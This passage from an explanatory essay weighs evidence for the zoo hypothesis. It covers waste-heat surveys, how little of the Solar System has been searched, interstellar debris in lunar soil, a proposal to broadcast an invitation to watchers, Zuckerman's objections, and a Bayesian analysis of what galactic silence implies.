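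Searches of other galaxies are less sensitive. Wright and colleagues describe an earlier survey of about 100,000 infrared sources. Most of its limits applied only to civilizations that captured at least 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight. Ordinary dusty galaxies also glow in the infrared, so a galaxy whose civilization captured less could be mistaken for one of them.

Even the limit for the Milky Way, one star in 1.5 million, allows about 67,000 such structures in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The limit also applies only to structures that exist now. Pinault and colleagues point out that if such structures fall apart within a few thousand years, nearly every star could have had one at some point without the survey detecting it.

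Cambias argues that zookeepers can't hide their heat, even by staying far away. Centauri Dreams quotes his reasoning that more distant keepers would need more energy to reach us and so would give off more heat. But the probe-launching civilization in Ivliev's example uses only about one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output, which is too little for any infrared survey of distant stars to detect.

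So searches for waste heat are evidence mainly against keepers that use a lot of energy. This is still useful, because instrumental convergence gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to want a lot of energy. If the galaxy's keepers use very little, we need to explain that as well as their restraint.

### How much of the Solar System has anyone searched?

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu give a formula for what a failed search reveals. Let *s* be the share of a region that people have searched finely enough to spot a probe. If a probe was initially as likely as not to be there, the probability that there is none after finding nothing is

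1/(2 − *s*)

Searching half of a region therefore raises this probability from 50 to about 67 per cent. The table applies the formula to their rough estimates from 2011.

| Region | Share searched | Probability that no probe is there |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
| Asteroid belt and Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | practically 50% |

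These percentages reflect how little people have searched, not how likely probes are. Before anybody looks, someone who puts the chance of a probe on Mars at one in a thousand should already be 99.9 per cent sure that there isn't one. The figure for Earth also covers only what is here today. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that traces of a civilization more than about four million years old would probably not survive on Earth, because weather and moving continents destroy them.

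The Moon and other geologically dead bodies keep a better record. Marks on their surfaces could last for up to hundreds of millions of years, according to *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (Henrique, Sheikh and Fields, 2026). A NASA orbiter has taken more than two million detailed pictures of the Moon, and another has taken over 92,000 of Mars, at resolutions as fine as 30 centimetres per pixel.

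However, a picture can contain a probe that nobody has noticed, since a 10-metre probe can look much like a 10-metre boulder. Henrique and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the archives to set a numerical limit on artificial structures. Software could do much of the searching. One program that flags anything unusual in the lunar pictures found the Apollo 17 lander, fresh craters and volcanic pits without being given any examples to learn from.

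Even fewer people have looked for probes in open space. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) calls the hunt for nearby artefacts "the least-traveled path" in the field, because it has usually required expensive space missions. The paper proposes looking for sunlight glinting off artificial surfaces at or above the height of geosynchronous satellites, which would avoid most confusion with military satellites. Such a search could find a shiny or derelict probe, but a keeper that wanted to stay hidden could paint its probe black or bury it in an asteroid.

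### Debris that a quarantine might not stop

In a 2026 paper, Crawford suggests looking for space debris, which keepers may be unable to control. The idea comes from A. V. Arkhipov, who argued in the 1990s that any civilization active in space will produce debris, and that some of it will end up in other planetary systems. Humans have made a great deal in about 70 years, with few operations beyond Earth orbit. A civilization that mined asteroids would make far more, and abandoned solar collectors would slowly collide and break down into dust.

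Pinault and colleagues worked out that light from a bright enough star would push the finest specks into interstellar space, where thin gas would slow them down and carry them along. Tough grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius could survive for 100 million to a billion years and drift some 3,000 light years. A few would fall on the Moon, where small impacts would gradually stir them into the top metre or so of soil.

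Most grains would hit the Moon too fast to survive in recognisable form, because they largely melt or vaporise above about 5 kilometres a second. But the pressure of sunlight slows grains on certain paths enough for a gentler landing. The flow of these slow grains onto the Moon is, by the paper's estimate, between 0.02 and 0.3 per cent of the flow through interstellar space.

A fleet enforcing the quarantine might turn back every starship yet be unable to stop specks smaller than most bacteria. The civilizations that made these specks need not have visited the Solar System or even left their own planetary system. Crawford therefore hopes that lunar soil could reveal how many spacefaring civilizations the Galaxy has had, even if all of them are now hiding from us.

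Nobody has searched lunar soil for debris from other civilizations, and a first attempt would be a weak test. Pinault and colleagues calculate that finding nothing in a cubic metre of soil would rule out only the possibility that suitable Sun-like stars typically release more than a tenth of Earth's mass in lasting debris over ten billion years. Humans send about 100 kilograms a year out of the Solar System, which over a billion years would total several trillion times less than that threshold. A search of the entire lunar surface could detect the amount humans would send out in about 100 million years, if it recognised every surviving grain.

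Searching even a cubic metre would be ambitious. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms, about a quarter to a third of that volume, and today's laboratories could not examine every grain in a cubic metre. The searchers would also have to rule out contamination from human spacecraft.

The test is also much better at detecting a crowded galaxy than a nearly empty one. If debris stays in clouds about 300 light years in radius, a search could find nothing because the Moon never passed through a cloud. By the paper's figures, this becomes a serious problem when fewer than about one suitable star in 10,000 has ever released debris. With three billion suitable stars in the Galaxy, that is about 300,000 stars, so ten ancient AIs that released little debris could easily leave none on the Moon.

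Finding a single artificial grain would show that another civilization had existed, but not that anyone was keeping a quarantine, because the grain's makers might have died out a billion years ago. It would still strengthen the case for restraint, because it would be harder to explain Earth's isolation by the absence of other civilizations.

Crawford suggests that living planets would also be hard to hide. If astronomers found that rich biospheres were common but saw no technology on any of them, we might suspect that technological civilizations were hiding. But astronomers would see the same thing if life often became complex but hardly ever developed technology, and Crawford thinks we may need interstellar probes to tell which explanation is right.

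### Inviting the keepers to reply

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* suggests asking any extraterrestrials who are watching to respond. An earlier project, led by Allen Tough, invited them through a website to make contact, for example by email, but they would have needed a connection to a computer on Earth to read the invitation. The 2015 proposal would instead use ordinary radio and television stations, since spacecraft have shown that these broadcasts can be picked up from space.

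The message would ask for help, acknowledge the zoo hypothesis and suggest a way to answer, such as replying on the same frequency. Many stations would broadcast it repeatedly, preferably at high television frequencies, which escape into space most easily. According to the proposal, sending it would add almost no danger, because anyone able to receive the message already knows that we are here.

By the time the proposal appeared, its author had set up a website where people could help draft the message. There seems to be no published record that anyone broadcast it.

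The proposal lists three possible explanations if nobody answers: no one is listening, the watchers did not receive the message, or they received it and ignored it. A fourth is that a reply has not had time to arrive, since watchers 50 light years away couldn't reply in less than a century. Ten years of silence would be evidence only about watchers within five light years.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that nearby watchers exist and, if they do, a 10 per cent chance that they would answer an invitation to make contact. Silence would then lower the probability that they exist from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. An invitation is a good test only of the idea that watchers are waiting for us to ask, but it is inexpensive to send, and an answer would show that they exist.

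An invitation would also change the moral position. Humanity has never asked its supposed keepers for anything, so they can tell themselves they are respecting our independence. They would need a better justification for ignoring an explicit request for help.

### Why hide from dinosaurs?

The astronomer Ben Zuckerman thinks the zoo hypothesis gets the order of events wrong. Zuckerman (2019) points out in *Why SETI Will Fail* that Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for about two billion years. Any civilization within a few hundred light years could have used that oxygen to tell that Earth had life, and millions of Sun-like stars have passed within that distance since then. He argues that curious civilizations would have sent ships and settled wherever was convenient, because they had no reason to hide from dinosaurs, trees and fish. By the time humans appeared, they would have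 been all over the Solar System "and very much in plain sight".

One reply is that, under the zoo hypothesis, alien visitors cleared out and hid only when humans became able to notice them. This makes the hypothesis easier to test. Visitors who had lived openly on the Moon for a hundred million years, for example, would have had to clean up all their quarries, roads and waste. Evidence of an abandoned settlement would support this version, and a thorough search that found nothing would count against it.

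Keepers might also have stayed away all along to protect what they were studying. A microbiologist takes care not to contaminate the dish, even though they aren't hiding from the bacteria. This could explain an untouched Earth, but not the absence of obvious bases on the Moon, where nothing lives.

The possibility that visitors are AIs provides a better reply to Zuckerman's objection. Zuckerman expects visitors to come in person because no recording can match the thrill of exploring, and to stay because home is far away. A machine might have neither motive. We could easily have missed a metre-long probe on an asteroid, even if it wasn't hiding, because so little of the Solar System has been searched closely. The objection is therefore strong against a large population of visitors but weak against a few small machines.

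Zuckerman (2021), in *'Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System*, argues that the first known visitor from another star system wasn't an alien craft, because its makers could have learned more from home. From 16 light years away, a set of space telescopes spread as far apart as Earth and the Moon could see Earth in more than ten times finer detail than a 10-metre telescope passing Earth at the Sun's distance. Zuckerman still expects curious civilizations to send something that stays. But if some were content to observe from home, they could watch Earth for thousands of years and leave nothing here for us to find.

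Zuckerman also objects that the zoo hypothesis gives humans a special importance. That seems fair if an advanced civilization is waiting for humans in particular to mature. It is less fair if a general rule protects every planet with life, since such a rule could exist for the sake of all living things.

### What silence is evidence for

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. In Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, we multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. We would be certain to observe silence if the rest of the galaxy were empty, or if every other civilization in it hid perfectly. The ratio is therefore 1, and silence does not change the odds between these two hypotheses.

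The table shows how this works with four hypotheses and invented starting probabilities. The last column covers a future search that finds nothing, even though it is so thorough that only perfect hiders could escape it.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of finding nothing so far | After finding nothing so far | After a complete search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 50% | 100% | 80% | 98% |
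| Perfect hiders | 1% | 100% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Careless hiders | 9% | 80% | 12% | 0% |
| Others who don't hide | 40% | 10% | 6% | 0% |

Silence makes both perfect hiders and an empty galaxy more probable, but only because it makes hypotheses that predicted we would see something less probable. Both gain in the same proportion, so an empty galaxy remains 50 times as likely as perfect hiders, however long we search. The gain for perfect hiders may be why some people see silence as support for the zoo hypothesis. If Crawford is right that the choice is between a zoo and near-emptiness, we can't decide between them from silence alone.

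The judgment then depends entirely on the starting odds, and perfect hiding starts at a disadvantage because it requires four things: others exist, they can reach us, they all hold back, and none of them ever slips up. If each of these had a one in three chance, given the ones before it, the hypothesis would start at about 1 per cent.

The probability of careless hiders rises from 9 to 12 per cent in the table because the searches so far would probably have missed them. If better searches of the Moon and the asteroids found nothing, this hypothesis would lose the most probability. A hypothesis with a specific release condition can also become less probable. Suppose someone predicts, with 90 per cent confidence, that keepers will reveal themselves within ten years of humans building a superintelligence. If they didn't, the odds of that hypothesis relative to an empty galaxy would fall to a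 tenth of what they had been.
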